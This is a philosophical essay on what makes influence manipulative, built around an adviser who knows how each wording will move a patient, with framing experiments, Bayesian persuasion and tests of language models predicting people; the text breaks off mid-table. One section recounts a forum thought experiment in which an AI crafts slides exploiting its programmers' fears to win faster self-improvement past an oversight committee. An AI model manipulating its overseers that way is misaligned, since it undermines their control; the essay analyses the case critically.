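# Manipulation by a speaker who can predict the listener: definitions by aim, by method and by effect

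## What manipulation is and where a definition can look for it

Manipulation is a way of getting people to believe, want or do something without reasoning with them or forcing them. Everyday examples are flattery, guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and playing on someone's fears. Philosophers have tried since the 1970s to say what these have in common, and they still disagree. The disagreement becomes pressing with a predicting speaker, who knows before speaking how each available wording would affect the listener's beliefs and choices, because choosing the words is then hard to tell apart from choosing their effect. A wording is anything the speaker could say, including its order, emphasis and length, and the speaker can also choose silence.

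### Between persuasion and coercion

Most accounts start from two related kinds of influence, rational persuasion and coercion. Rational persuasion influences a person by giving her reasons she can weigh. Coercion, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the word in *Manipulation*, involves threatened or actual force, and it usually happens in the open. A thief who says "your money or your life", for example, needs the victim to understand the threat.

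Manipulation lies somewhere between persuading someone by argument and forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, includes a case from a 1986 history of informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is his best course, and he could still say no, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her.

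This middle region also includes influence that isn't manipulative. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one good suit does little to justify, but hardly anyone would call that manipulative. The same goes for many appeals to the Golden Rule, which work by getting a person to imagine how something would feel. Some further feature must therefore distinguish the manipulative cases. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call the search for it the demarcation problem. They add that philosophers don't understand coercion or persuasion very well either, so defining manipulation as whatever is neither would not explain much.

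Researchers who study AI systems have adopted the contrast between manipulation and rational persuasion, but they do not agree on what manipulation is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as influencing people's decisions by deliberately getting round or weakening their capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as influencing someone in order to achieve a goal without her full awareness or understanding. An obvious guilt trip could fit the first definition but not the second, because it can arguably weaken a daughter's reasoning and make her give in even when she sees exactly what her mother is doing.

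The word also covers changing the situation a person faces, which has little to do with anyone's state of mind. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) calls this situational manipulation and distinguishes it from psychological manipulation, using a story by the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, and the admitting officer turns him away. He climbs a water tower, the police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic admits him. He fooled the police about his state of mind, but the admitting officer already knew what he was doing. He got her to admit him by changing the situation she faced. A speaker who only informs a listener about options that already exist can manipulate her only psychologically, so from here on "manipulation" means the psychological kind.

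### Deception

On a common definition, which Sunstein takes from the philosopher Arnold Isenberg, a lie is a statement that the speaker disbelieves and intends someone else to believe. Deception, a wider category, means intentionally causing false beliefs, and true statements are often enough to do that. One of Sunstein's examples is a seller who stresses that a house has needed no repairs for ten years when it will clearly need many in the next six months.

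Some philosophers have held that all manipulation is deception, and others that all deception is manipulation. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that the two only partly overlap. His examples of manipulation without deception are open guilt trips and open flattery. His example of deception without manipulation is a grumpy man at a street corner. When a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market, the man says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation, although he knows the answer. He has lied, but he hasn't worked on the passer-by's mind or drawn him into a scheme. Cohen admits that this second case rests on what manipulation is typically like, because there is no agreed definition to test it against. The guilt trips are harder to dispute, and they are enough to show that an honest speaker can still manipulate.

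Cohen distinguishes deceiving a person from keeping her in the dark, but follows the philosopher Thomas Carson in holding that withholding information can be deception when someone is clearly expected to provide it, has promised to, or has a professional duty to. Doctors and paid advisers usually have such a duty, unlike a stranger on a train.

### What it is and when it is wrong

Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, says a theory of manipulation should explain precisely what the word means and what moral status manipulation has. Noggle calls these the identification question and the evaluation question. Few philosophers answer both at once by defining manipulation as wrongful influence. Allen Wood, as Jongepier and Klenk explain, objects to that definition because people use the word to explain why something is wrong. Someone who asks what is bad about social media learns something when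 she hears that it is manipulative. She would learn much less if "manipulative" just meant "influencing people wrongly".

There are also cases in which manipulation looks justified. An interrogator might play on a captured terrorist's emotions to find out where the bomb is. Sunstein mentions a person who manipulates a spouse to reduce a serious risk to the spouse's health. A common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, meaning wrong unless something in the situation cancels or outweighs the wrong. Still, people who call someone manipulative are nearly always complaining, and a definition should make sense of that complaint. It can do so without including wrongness if it defines manipulation through a feature that people have independent reason to dislike, such as interference with reasoning.

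The two answers still constrain each other. Anyone who counts every influence other than persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and also thinks manipulation is always wrong, has to conclude that a job applicant does wrong by dressing well. The rest of the inquiry is mainly about identifying manipulation. Finding that a speaker manipulated a listener does not settle whether the speaker should have done so, and a speaker who did not manipulate may still have done wrong in another way, such as by being careless with the facts.

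### Mara and her adviser

Mara is ill and has to choose between an operation and a drug treatment. Her adviser can describe the choice to her in several ways, all of them accurate. She will choose the operation if her credence that it is better for her exceeds 0.5, and the drug otherwise. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, so a credence of 0.80 means that she thinks the operation is 80 per cent likely to be better. The adviser knows in advance what credence each description would leave her with.

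| Option | What the adviser does | Mara's credence that the operation is better for her | What she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says "90 of 100 patients are alive after five years" | 0.80 | Operation |
| B | Says "10 of 100 are dead within five years" | 0.45 | Drug |
| C | Gives both figures, survival first | 0.65 | Operation |
| D | Gives a full briefing, with ample time for questions | 0.60 | Operation |
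| Silence | Says nothing | 0.30 | Drug |

The numbers are invented for illustration. A and B report the same fact about the same hundred patients, yet they put Mara at points 0.35 apart, on opposite sides of the line. If the adviser says A, C or D, she has the operation. If the adviser says B or nothing, she takes the drug. Nothing else varies, so the adviser's choice among the five options, including silence, settles her treatment, and the adviser knows it. Whether an adviser in this position can avoid manipulating Mara depends on what manipulation is.

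No option contains a lie, and it is not obvious that any of them deceives her. A credence of 0.80 is at worst higher than the evidence warrants, which is different from a false belief such as "this house needs no repairs".

The pair A and B has a long history in medicine. McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients would live and others how many would die. In all three groups, surgery was substantially more attractive to those who read how many would live. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that 75 per cent of all participants chose surgery when given the survival figures and 58 per cent when given the mortality figures. When they repeated the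 experiment with 150 students in Milan, the gap was far wider, with 81.3 per cent choosing surgery when given the survival figures and 20.0 per cent when given the mortality figures. Students of medicine and statistics were no less affected than the rest.

Macchi and Zulato also found a reason to be careful with this result. In the mortality version, 10 of 100 surgery patients die during treatment, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. These are running totals, but some students added them together and got 108 deaths among 100 people. So in a second experiment the researchers rewrote the figures as 10 deaths, then 22 more, then 34 more. The two versions then produced almost the same result, with 73.3 per cent choosing surgery when given the survival figures and 71.1 per cent when given the mortality figures. A good part of the famous effect may therefore come from people adding up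 the running totals by mistake.

There is nothing to add up in Mara's figures, so that explanation can't fully account for her case. A single figure does seem to affect at least how people feel. According to the research summary in *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (2026), people worry more about a 1 per cent likelihood of having a serious disease than about a 99 per cent likelihood of not having it, though that finding concerns worry rather than choice of treatment. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* offers a rough parallel to option C. In its experiment, people who saw both survival and mortality figures leaned towards surgery more than people who saw only mortality figures, much as those who saw only survival figures did.

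Tone can have some of the same effects as numbers. Ahmad, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations*, showed 195 American adults the same scan report of torn knee cartilage, followed by one of three messages from a doctor. Of those whose message referred to damage, 73.8 per cent preferred an injection or surgery, compared with 53.7 per cent of those with a neutral message. The sample was small, and the participants, whose average age was 34, were imagining themselves at 60, so the exact size of the gap is not very reliable.

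All of these experiments compare groups, so nobody can tell from the figures of 75 and 58 per cent which patients would have switched. The example goes beyond what the experimenters could do, because Mara's adviser knows whether she would switch.

### Four places to look

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation has a single definition. Noggle reports Felicia Ackerman's argument that the word is associated with a cluster of features, including deceptiveness, pressure and interference with deliberation, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Even so, anyone deciding whether the adviser manipulates Mara has to point to some feature of the case.

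Jongepier and Klenk sort recent accounts by whether they define manipulation by the outcome of the influence, the process by which it works, or a norm that it violates. They leave out the speaker's intentions because any requirement about intentions would presumably apply to coercion as well, and so could not distinguish manipulation from coercion. But nobody suspects Mara's adviser of coercion. The hard question in her case is whether the adviser is manipulating or informing her, and the adviser's intentions may matter a great deal to the answer. This suggests dividing the accounts slightly differently.

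On an aim-based definition, an influence is manipulative because of what the speaker is trying to bring about, so we need to know what the adviser wanted to achieve by saying A. On a method-based definition, it is manipulative because of how it works on the listener, typically by bypassing or impairing her reasoning. On an effect-based definition, it is manipulative because of the beliefs or choices it leaves her with, so we need to compare her 0.80 with some other credence she might have had. On an explanation-based definition, an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to have a certain effect helps explain why it occurred, whether or not anyone intended that effect.

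The last of these is the least familiar. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps whichever ones make people buy more or stay longer. It might keep a version that anyone would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen it on purpose. Perhaps nobody did, but users still see that version because of how it affects them.

Suppose two advisers both say A to Mara, and both know about the 0.80. One says it to get her into surgery. The other quotes survival figures out of habit and would have done so whatever the effect on her. In both cases Mara hears the same sentence, thinks it over in the same way and has the same operation. Anyone who looks only at the method or only at the effect has to judge the two advisers alike, even though their aims and their reasons for saying A differ.

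## The argument that a predicting speaker cannot avoid manipulating

The adviser who quotes survival figures out of habit seems innocent, at least next to the one who quotes them to get Mara into surgery. But both knew that she would choose the operation if they said A and the drug if they said B. On one argument, that knowledge is enough to make both of them manipulators, and no other choice of words would have helped. The argument has five premises:

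1. The speaker has to use some wording or stay silent.
2. The options would leave the listener with different beliefs or choices.
3. The speaker knows what each option would do.
4. Anyone who knowingly chooses among options with different effects steers the listener towards the effect of the chosen option.
5. To steer a listener in this way is to manipulate her.

It follows that a predicting speaker manipulates the listener whatever they say, and even if they say nothing. Premises 1 to 3 only describe the situation of Mara's adviser, so anyone who rejects the conclusion in her case has to reject premise 4 or 5.

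### Albert's slides

An early version of the argument appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, Douglas_Reay (2014) imagined a young AI called Albert that wants to be friendly to its programmers and open with them. Albert discovers that a financial company is letting a rival AI improve itself as fast as it can, and concludes that the programmers should let Albert improve faster too. It prepares slides that are as accurate and neutral as it can make them, but predicts that the programmers will still stick to their contract and wait for an oversight committee. So it prepares other slides that it predicts will persuade them. These echo horror films the programmers have seen and exploit their poor grasp of exponential growth.

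Many of the commenters discussed whether Albert may manipulate people for a good cause. One of them, apparently a user called VAuroch, doubted that Albert could avoid manipulating them. On this view, presenting a conclusion on slides instead of in plain text is already manipulation if Albert knows that the response will differ. The commenter wrote that someone who can reliably predict what you will do in response "cannot help but manipulate you".

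Albert wrote the neutral slides before it forecast anything, and the forecast didn't change a word of them. Oddly, this means that showing them would have been innocent before the forecast and manipulative after it. Albert could then have stayed innocent by not forecasting. Another commenter wanted that, arguing that a friendly AI should not simulate how it could manipulate its programmers. Somebody replied that an AI can't tell whether a promise never to manipulate is worth making unless it works out what would happen either way. Not forecasting also has a more ordinary drawback, since a doctor who never wonders how a patient will take the news, or whether he will understand the word "metastatic", is usually a worse doctor.

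Another proposal in the thread was for Albert's safety systems to suspend it as soon as it began optimising over predictions of the programmers' reactions. The reply was that this would rule out far too much, because an AI that wants anything from its programmers, even just information about what they value, has to choose its words based on how it expects them to respond. Even trying to ask a clear question would trigger the suspension.

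The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong arrived at a similar position by thinking about explanation. An AI with only good intentions, explaining something important, will simplify and leave out details, including some that are arguably relevant. It will stress whatever helps the listener understand and play down whatever would confuse them. A clever manipulator does all of this too. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because people can manipulate each other even by telling the whole truth in the right order.

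Armstrong thought the only difference left was whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. But understanding is hard to measure. Rewarding an AI for producing it also gives the AI a set of mental states to aim for in the listener, which again looks like manipulation. He concluded that there is no boundary between explaining and manipulating, although developers could still ban some extreme practices.

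One reader asked whether a teacher who aims at her students' understanding is manipulating them, and added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so deciding whether it is manipulation requires some values. Another reader objected that the failure of a few simple definitions doesn't show that no definition exists. That objection seems right. Armstrong's comparison shows that listing what an explainer and a manipulator each do with the words isn't enough to tell them apart. We might still be able to tell them apart by their aims, or by their reasons for choosing those words.

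### Two meanings of "steer"

"Steer" may not mean the same thing in premises 4 and 5, though premise 4 sounds obvious and premise 5 plausible. In a weak sense, you steer someone if you know that what she does depends on what you say. A stronger sense requires that you choose your words because of what they will lead her to do.

A passenger asks a railway clerk when the next train leaves. The clerk knows that she will run if he says "in four minutes" and buy a coffee if he says "in forty". It leaves in four minutes, so he says so, and she runs. He has steered her in the weak sense, but hardly anyone would say that he manipulated her. People predict each other this well every day, so if weak steering were manipulation, ordinary life would be full of manipulation that nobody complains about.

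In the strong sense, premise 4 is false. The adviser who quotes survival figures out of habit knows how they will affect Mara but doesn't choose them for that reason. (How much the difference between foreseeing and intending matters morally is a separate question.) Premise 5 also remains doubtful, because people shout "Fire!" to make others leave the building, and that isn't manipulation. Choosing words for their effect may well be part of manipulation, but there must also be something wrong with the aim, the method or the result.

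A defender of the argument could reply that the clerk had only one true answer, whereas Mara's adviser has four accurate wordings. The truth of A explains why the adviser didn't lie, but not why the adviser chose A over B, which is also accurate. Habit might explain that choice, but once the adviser knows how the habit will affect Mara, keeping to it is also a choice.

The argument is right that a predicting speaker can't plead ignorance of the effects and, where several wordings are true, can't justify choosing one just by pointing out that it is true. The speaker needs another reason, but that reason may be a good one. For example, the speaker may choose the full briefing, D, because it would help Mara make a difficult decision. A speaker can therefore have to justify a choice of wording without having manipulated anyone by making it.

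The ordinary idea of manipulation may not even apply to a listener whom the speaker can predict completely. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes connects how people think about agents with a feeling that some things are inherently unpredictable.

### Nudges and the crowded subway

Defenders of nudges begin from much the same premises and reach the opposite conclusion. A nudge, as Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word, is a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately introduces to help people choose better. A surgeon nudges a patient when she quotes the survival rate because she thinks he should have the operation, and a cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting the salads at eye level.

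Defenders of nudging argue that there is no neutral alternative. The surgeon has to give the figures as survival or as mortality, and if she gives both, she has to give one first. The manager has to put something at eye level. Some defenders conclude that, since they can't avoid influencing people, choosing the influence deliberately isn't manipulative. In the LessWrong argument, the same premise leads to the opposite conclusion, that every predicting speaker manipulates.

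In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle answers the defence with a story. Jones is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He takes advantage of the crush to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that obviously doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, people can't escape some non-rational influences, but that doesn't justify deliberately using such influences on them.

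The reply succeeds against the nudge defence, at least when that defence rests on inevitability alone. It doesn't show that the surgeon's nudge is manipulative, because she may have a better justification than having to say something. Unlike Jones, who wanted to harm his rival, she wants to help her patient.

The story also counts against the LessWrong argument. The story depends on the difference between bumping into people because the car is full and bumping a particular man out of the door to get his job. Suppose Jones has perfect foresight and knows whom he will jostle whichever way he leans. He still has to lean somewhere. If he leans towards the pole because he needs something to hold, he isn't doing what he did to his rival, even if he knows he will tread on someone's foot. His foresight makes him responsible for taking some care over where he leans, but knowing that he will jostle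 someone doesn't by itself make the lean an attack.

Noggle points out that even when a nudge only provides information, the choice of which facts to present can affect people's decisions. Accurate nutrition labels on food might lead people to choose by health when they would otherwise have chosen by taste. Mara's adviser can influence her in the same way. Five-year survival is one fact among many, and if the adviser dwelt on the length of the recovery instead, Mara might make the opposite choice.

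### How far a rational listener is protected

Perhaps steering is dangerous only because listeners reason badly. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow study what a speaker can do to a listener who reasons perfectly. This listener is Bayesian, meaning that she revises her credences exactly as the probability calculus requires. In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if hers reaches 0.5.

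The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and whom to call. The law then obliges him to report the full result. If he doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If he investigates so thoroughly that the truth always comes out, she convicts in 30 per cent of cases. But he can do better with a carefully chosen test that has two possible results. A guilty defendant always gets the incriminating result. An innocent one gets it with probability 3/7 and the clearing result with probability 4/7. Out of 100 defendants, this happens:

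| | Incriminating result | Clearing result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Judge's credence in guilt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 on average |

When the judge sees the incriminating result, she knows that half of the defendants who get it are guilty. This makes her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers, which is to convict. She convicts 60 defendants out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as possible.

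A rule about averages protects her. Before she hears the result, the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the credence she has now. Here that average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor can't make her more confident of guilt in some cases without making her less confident in others. Since a conviction needs a credence of at least 0.5, he can't get convictions in more than 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this rule is the only limit, so every spread of credences with the right average would result from some investigation.

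The protection is real but fairly weak. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and gets 70 verdicts out of 100 right. With the prosecutor's test, she convicts 60 people, 30 of them guilty, and clears 40 innocent ones, so she still gets 70 right. If this is manipulation, its target reasons flawlessly and knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Good reasoning therefore doesn't prevent steering, even in the strong sense.

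Mara's numbers are close to the judge's. If her adviser says nothing, her credence is 0.30, and she needs more than 0.5 to choose the operation. If she were Bayesian and understood how her adviser had designed the inquiry into her case, the adviser could get her to choose surgery in just under 60 per cent of the cases she thought possible. But A and B give a Bayesian the same information about the operation, provided she can do the subtraction that converts one figure into the other. Her credence would differ between them only if she took the wording as evidence of something else, such as what the adviser thinks she should do. If Mara's gap of 0.35 comes from the wording itself, she isn't Bayesian, and the rule about averages doesn't apply to her. An adviser could raise every patient's credence by giving them all the survival figures, with no offsetting falls among other patients.

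The rule also depends on the prosecutor having to report whatever he finds. Suppose he can run the test three times, independently, and report only a result he likes. A guilty defendant still always produces an incriminating result, but an innocent one now produces at least one with probability 1 − (4/7)³, or about 0.81. If the judge thinks he ran a single test, she will convict about 87 defendants out of 100. If she knows what he is doing, she will realize that only 30 of those 87 are guilty, so her credence in each one's guilt will be about 0.35 and she will acquit them all. She therefore needs to know how the prosecutor selects the evidence as well as how to reason from it.

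Mara's adviser is more like this second prosecutor, because the adviser knows the facts before choosing the words. The rule about averages describes what the listener, or someone who shares her starting beliefs, should expect. A speaker who already knows more can expect to move her in a particular direction. For example, someone who knows that the defendant is guilty can be sure that even the original test will raise the judge's credence from 0.3 to 0.5. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* addresses the general question of what one Bayesian should expect another to believe after new evidence when they start with different beliefs.

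A speaker with this advantage can use true reports to mislead a listener who reasons correctly. One of Armstrong's readers gave an example with two gambles. The listener expects the first to pay about 1 and the second about 2. They actually pay 1/2 and 2/3 on average, so she is too optimistic about both but prefers the better one. The speaker then shows her many honest results from the second gamble and none from the first. She learns that the second pays about 2/3, still believes that the first pays about 1, and switches to the first, which is worse. The reader thought that a speaker who did this intentionally would be manipulating her.

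### Forecasts that make themselves true

A speaker cannot avoid all this by giving up advice and making only accurate forecasts if announcing a forecast affects whether it comes true. Suppose Mara asks how likely she is to have the operation, and treats the answer as a hint about what suits her. If the adviser announces any figure below 50 per cent, she loses confidence in surgery and her chance of having it is 10 per cent. If the adviser announces 50 per cent or more, her chance is 70 per cent.

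The adviser can now say either "10 per cent" or "70 per cent" and be right. In general, let f(p) be the probability of an event once the speaker has announced that its probability is p. An accurate forecast is any p for which f(p) = p. There may be one such number or several. There may be none if the listener tends to do the opposite of what the speaker forecasts.

Mara's adviser would be accurate in saying either 10 or 70 per cent, so something other than accuracy has to determine the choice. Suppose the adviser's employer scores forecasts by squared error (the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0). The expected error of an accurate forecast p is then p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for 10 per cent and 0.21 for 70 per cent. An adviser who wanted only to score well would say "10 per cent", and Mara would probably take the drug. The adviser would have steered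 her towards it because that made her easier to predict, for reasons unrelated to her health.

AI researchers face a version of this problem when they consider building models that only predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) assumes a "myopic" predictor, one that makes each output the best prediction it can and never uses an early output to make later predictions easier. A myopic adviser would not say something today to make Mara more predictable next week. Myopia doesn't help with the choice between 10 and 70, because both are single forecasts, and aiming for the best single forecast leads the adviser to say 10. The adviser could decline to forecast, but would also be able to predict how that would affect Mara.

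### How well language models predict people's reactions

Premise 3 is an idealisation, so it matters how close real systems come to it. The two things to measure are how a message changes a group's answers on average and how a particular person will respond.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested how well three language models estimate average effects. They took an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 psychological interventions about climate change or none, and asked the models to simulate each participant from a profile. The models' estimates were wrong by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, while those of two simple regression methods were wrong by only 4.3 to 4.4. Yet the models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, with typical errors of 24 to 26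 points against about 23 to 24. A model can therefore give realistic answers and still estimate the effect of a message poorly.

When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic overall, but the estimates of the effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. Asking the models to reason through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour worked better, reducing the error in the average effects to between 5.4 and 5.8 points.

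The models were worst at predicting what people would do. Among the human participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action, at 0.11. In the answers that GPT-4o-mini simulated, the correlation was 0.39. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the other way, that model generally shifted its predictions about attitudes in the right direction, but its predictions about action followed no clear pattern. Mara's adviser avoids this difficulty because the example stipulates that her choice follows automatically from her credence. A real adviser would have to predict the patient's belief and then, separately, what the patient would do about it.

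All three models were small and already old by 2026, so these results don't tell us how well the strongest current models would do.

The most direct evidence on predicting individuals comes from "digital twins", language models given detailed information about a particular person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both in 19 studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748 out of 1, compared with 0.746 when the same model was given only the person's demographic details and 0.734 when it was given nothing about the person. The hundreds of extra answers therefore added very little accuracy, though they helped somewhat with telling people apart. The twins' average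 answers were also off by about 0.35 standard deviations.

Peng and colleagues mostly compared answers to questions, which is easier than predicting how a given wording would change someone's answer. They mention an earlier test in which digital twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that researchers had found in people.

Predictions about one person's reaction to two wordings are also very hard to check. Once Mara has heard A, nobody can find out what she would have thought if she had heard B first. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can observe the same simulated respondent both with and without a treatment. They can then compute an effect for each simulated person, but they have no matching measurement from the real one. So even for a very good predictor of individuals, most of the evidence of its accuracy would have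 to be indirect, such as correct predictions of the averages in many small groups.

However, speakers can steer people without predicting how each person will react. A developer could train a model to produce persuasive replies even if the model never forecasts anyone's reaction. A speaker who knows only how people respond on average can also steer a crowd. If real patients responded like the participants in McNeil and colleagues' lung cancer experiment, a hospital that always quoted survival rates would perform about 170 more operations per 1,000 patients than one that always quoted mortality rates.

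## Definitions by the speaker's aim

On an aim-based definition, an adviser who says A to get Mara into surgery can be manipulating her, but an adviser who says A out of habit is not. Philosophers disagree about which aims count as manipulative. It is also unclear what it means for an AI system to have an aim.

### Trying to lead someone astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. By these norms, beliefs should be true, and someone making a decision should attend to all the true beliefs relevant to it and no others. Desires should match a person's own view of what she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and make things stand out only as much as they matter.

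One of Noggle's examples involves neither lies nor new information. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and it is Gretel's turn. She already knows that Hansel wants Chinese food. He sulks to make her give his preference more weight than it deserves under the turn-taking rule, which they both think is fair.

The norms in this definition are those the speaker thinks apply to the listener. Noggle defends this by comparing manipulation with lying, since someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. He also argues that a rule against manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are breaking it, and a speaker can be sure only of his own view of what the listener should think and feel.

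On this definition, no technique is manipulative in itself. Someone might describe starving children in vivid detail to make a listener care as much as the speaker thinks their suffering deserves. Noggle calls that moral persuasion, even though it works on the feelings. If Mara's adviser thinks the evidence supports a credence of 0.60, which is where the full briefing would leave her, then trying to push her to 0.80 is manipulative. An adviser who thinks 0.80 is right, and says A for that reason, is only counselling her.

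Claudia Mills had proposed a narrower definition in 1995. She says a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good" and knows that they are bad, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Mills also judges the reasons by the manipulator's own standards. Her definition doesn't cover Hansel's sulking, because he doesn't offer Gretel any reasons. It doesn't clearly cover A either, because 90 survivors in 100 is a good reason to consider surgery. For it to apply, the adviser would have to be passing off something else as a reason, perhaps the reassuring sound of the word "alive".

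### Wanting a result and not caring how

Many manipulators seem to want only a result. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk discusses a cafeteria manager who nudges people towards salad. If they choose it for poor reasons, that is at most a side effect of what the manager wants. Klenk thinks that the nudge is manipulation and that Noggle's 1996 definition misses it.

Marcia Baron's view covers such people more easily. She argued in 2014 that a manipulator may aim only to get someone to do what he wants, and be reckless about how. On this view, an adviser who wants Mara to have the operation and uses whatever wording will get her to agree is manipulative, even without wishing to make her overconfident. The adviser would not be manipulative if they took care to help her decide for herself, while still wanting her to have the operation.

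Baron doesn't object to influencing people as such. In an earlier paper (2003), she described manipulativeness as a vice of excess, whose opposite is failing to step in when one should, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle replies that excess alone can't identify manipulation, since someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop is overdoing it but isn't manipulating anyone.

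Klenk also describes a politician who wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting the environment, although she doesn't care about the environment. He counts her as a manipulator, and he defines manipulation by the speaker's indifference to whether the influence reveals reasons. Similarly, an adviser might give Mara the full briefing only because it will lead to an operation that earns the hospital money. Noggle's 1996 definition excludes this adviser, who isn't trying to make Mara think badly. That seems right as long as the briefing is complete, since a disinterested adviser would have given her the same one. Still, Mara would have good reason to be wary of this adviser's next briefing.

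Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their intention. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives she thinks give her too little attention. Joan could plausibly be trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Manne even thinks that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. If she is right, a speaker who honestly denies manipulating someone may still be doing it, and Noggle was wrong to think that manipulators can always tell what they are doing.

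Noggle now defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake, a view he published in 2025 as the "Mistake Account". The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion, or it may be an akratic choice, meaning one that goes against the person's own better judgement. Including akratic choices is meant to cover pressure, such as nagging someone until she gives in although she still thinks she shouldn't. The definition is no longer purely aim-based, because it depends on how the influence works as well as, or instead of, what the speaker is attempting. Noggle writes that it remains to be seen whether people will accept the claim about pressure. One reason for doubt is that someone can give in to pressure without acting against his own judgement. For example, a patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with his doctor may think that the good terms are worth it.

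### Defining intention without assuming a mind

To apply an aim-based definition to an AI system, we need to know what the system intends. Several researchers define intention by how a system's choices would change if its circumstances changed, so they don't need to settle whether it has a mind.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by the probabilities it assigns to the effects of its actions and by how much it values each outcome (its utilities). Roughly, the agent intends to affect something if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that thing been going to turn out the same whatever it did. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, while Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb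 if it made no difference to whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it made no difference to whether Sibella died. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, develop this into a test for particular outcomes. Let π be the agent's policy (its rule for choosing what to do), let π′ be an alternative policy, and let U be the agent's utility. The agent intends outcome o if, for some π′,

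expected U under π ≤ expected U under π′ with o guaranteed to turn out as it would under π.

An agent intends a set of outcomes only if it might as well do something else once those outcomes are guaranteed. The set must also be as small as possible, because otherwise any side effect could be added to the real goal and would count as intended.

The smallest set may still contain several outcomes. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and none of these would be enough on its own. If all three benefits were guaranteed whether or not she gave, she would keep her money, so she intends all three. Giving also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but that isn't one of her reasons, so she doesn't intend it.

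Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome. Suppose a recommendation algorithm earns reward when a user watches videos, and it earns the highest reward when she falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep. Yet under the earlier definition, it intends the user to watch only when she is asleep, because that is the best outcome it considers possible. Under the corrected definition, an agent can intend only outcomes that it believes its own choice brings about.

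### The test applied to Mara's adviser

Two hypothetical advisers both choose A. The partisan adviser wants Mara to have the operation and values that at 10 points. The hurried adviser doesn't mind which treatment she has, but values her hearing a correct figure at 10 points. Both lose points for the time each option takes: 1 for A, 2 for B (their notes list survival figures, so B requires a quick subtraction), 3 for C, 6 for D and none for silence. These numbers are also invented.

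| Option | Partisan adviser | Partisan adviser, if the operation is certain | Hurried adviser | Hurried adviser, if the operation is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | −2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
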